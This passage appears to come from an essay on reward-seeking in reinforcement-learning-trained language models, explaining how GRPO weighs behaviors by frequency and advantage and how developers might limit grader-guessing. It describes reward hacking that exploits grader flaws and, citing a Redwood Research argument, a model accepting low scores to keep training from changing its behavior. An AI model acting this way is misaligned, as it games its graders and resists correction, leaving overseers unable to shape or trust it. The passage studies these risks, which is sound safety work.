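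However, doing what the user wants is also a strategy that works almost everywhere. Variety alone does not favor the grader over the user, unless the grader rewards things the user wouldn't want or its wishes are easier to guess. Much also depends on how the model behaves before reinforcement learning begins. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behavior's weight under GRPO grows with each batch in proportion to

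(share of attempts that show the behavior) × (their average advantage)

Suppose half of a model's attempts come from trying to help the user, with an average advantage of 0.1, and 1% come from guessing at the grader, with an average advantage of 1. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.05 and 0.01, so training at first strengthens helping the user five times as fast, even though guessing at the grader has ten times the advantage per attempt. If guessing becomes common enough, training will strengthen it faster than helping. Across 318 training runs, the report found that frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behavior better than starting frequency alone. A developer may therefore be able to limit reward-seeking by making good intentions common before reinforcement learning starts and by fixing graders that reward cheating.

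Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously some related motives that training could favor, and that these carry different risks. For example, a model might care more about whether training preserves its present behavior than about its score on the current task. It could then accept a low score now to gain more influence later, and a test for sensitivity to the grader might miss this motive.

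Dividing the reward into several objectives wouldn't prevent any of this, because a model can learn to satisfy five graders as well as one. A more accurate critic wouldn't prevent it either, because it helps the policy find whatever behavior the reward favors, including behavior that exploits a flaw in the grader. Separate objectives could still make the problem easier to notice if one grader checked for honesty in a way the model couldn't predict.
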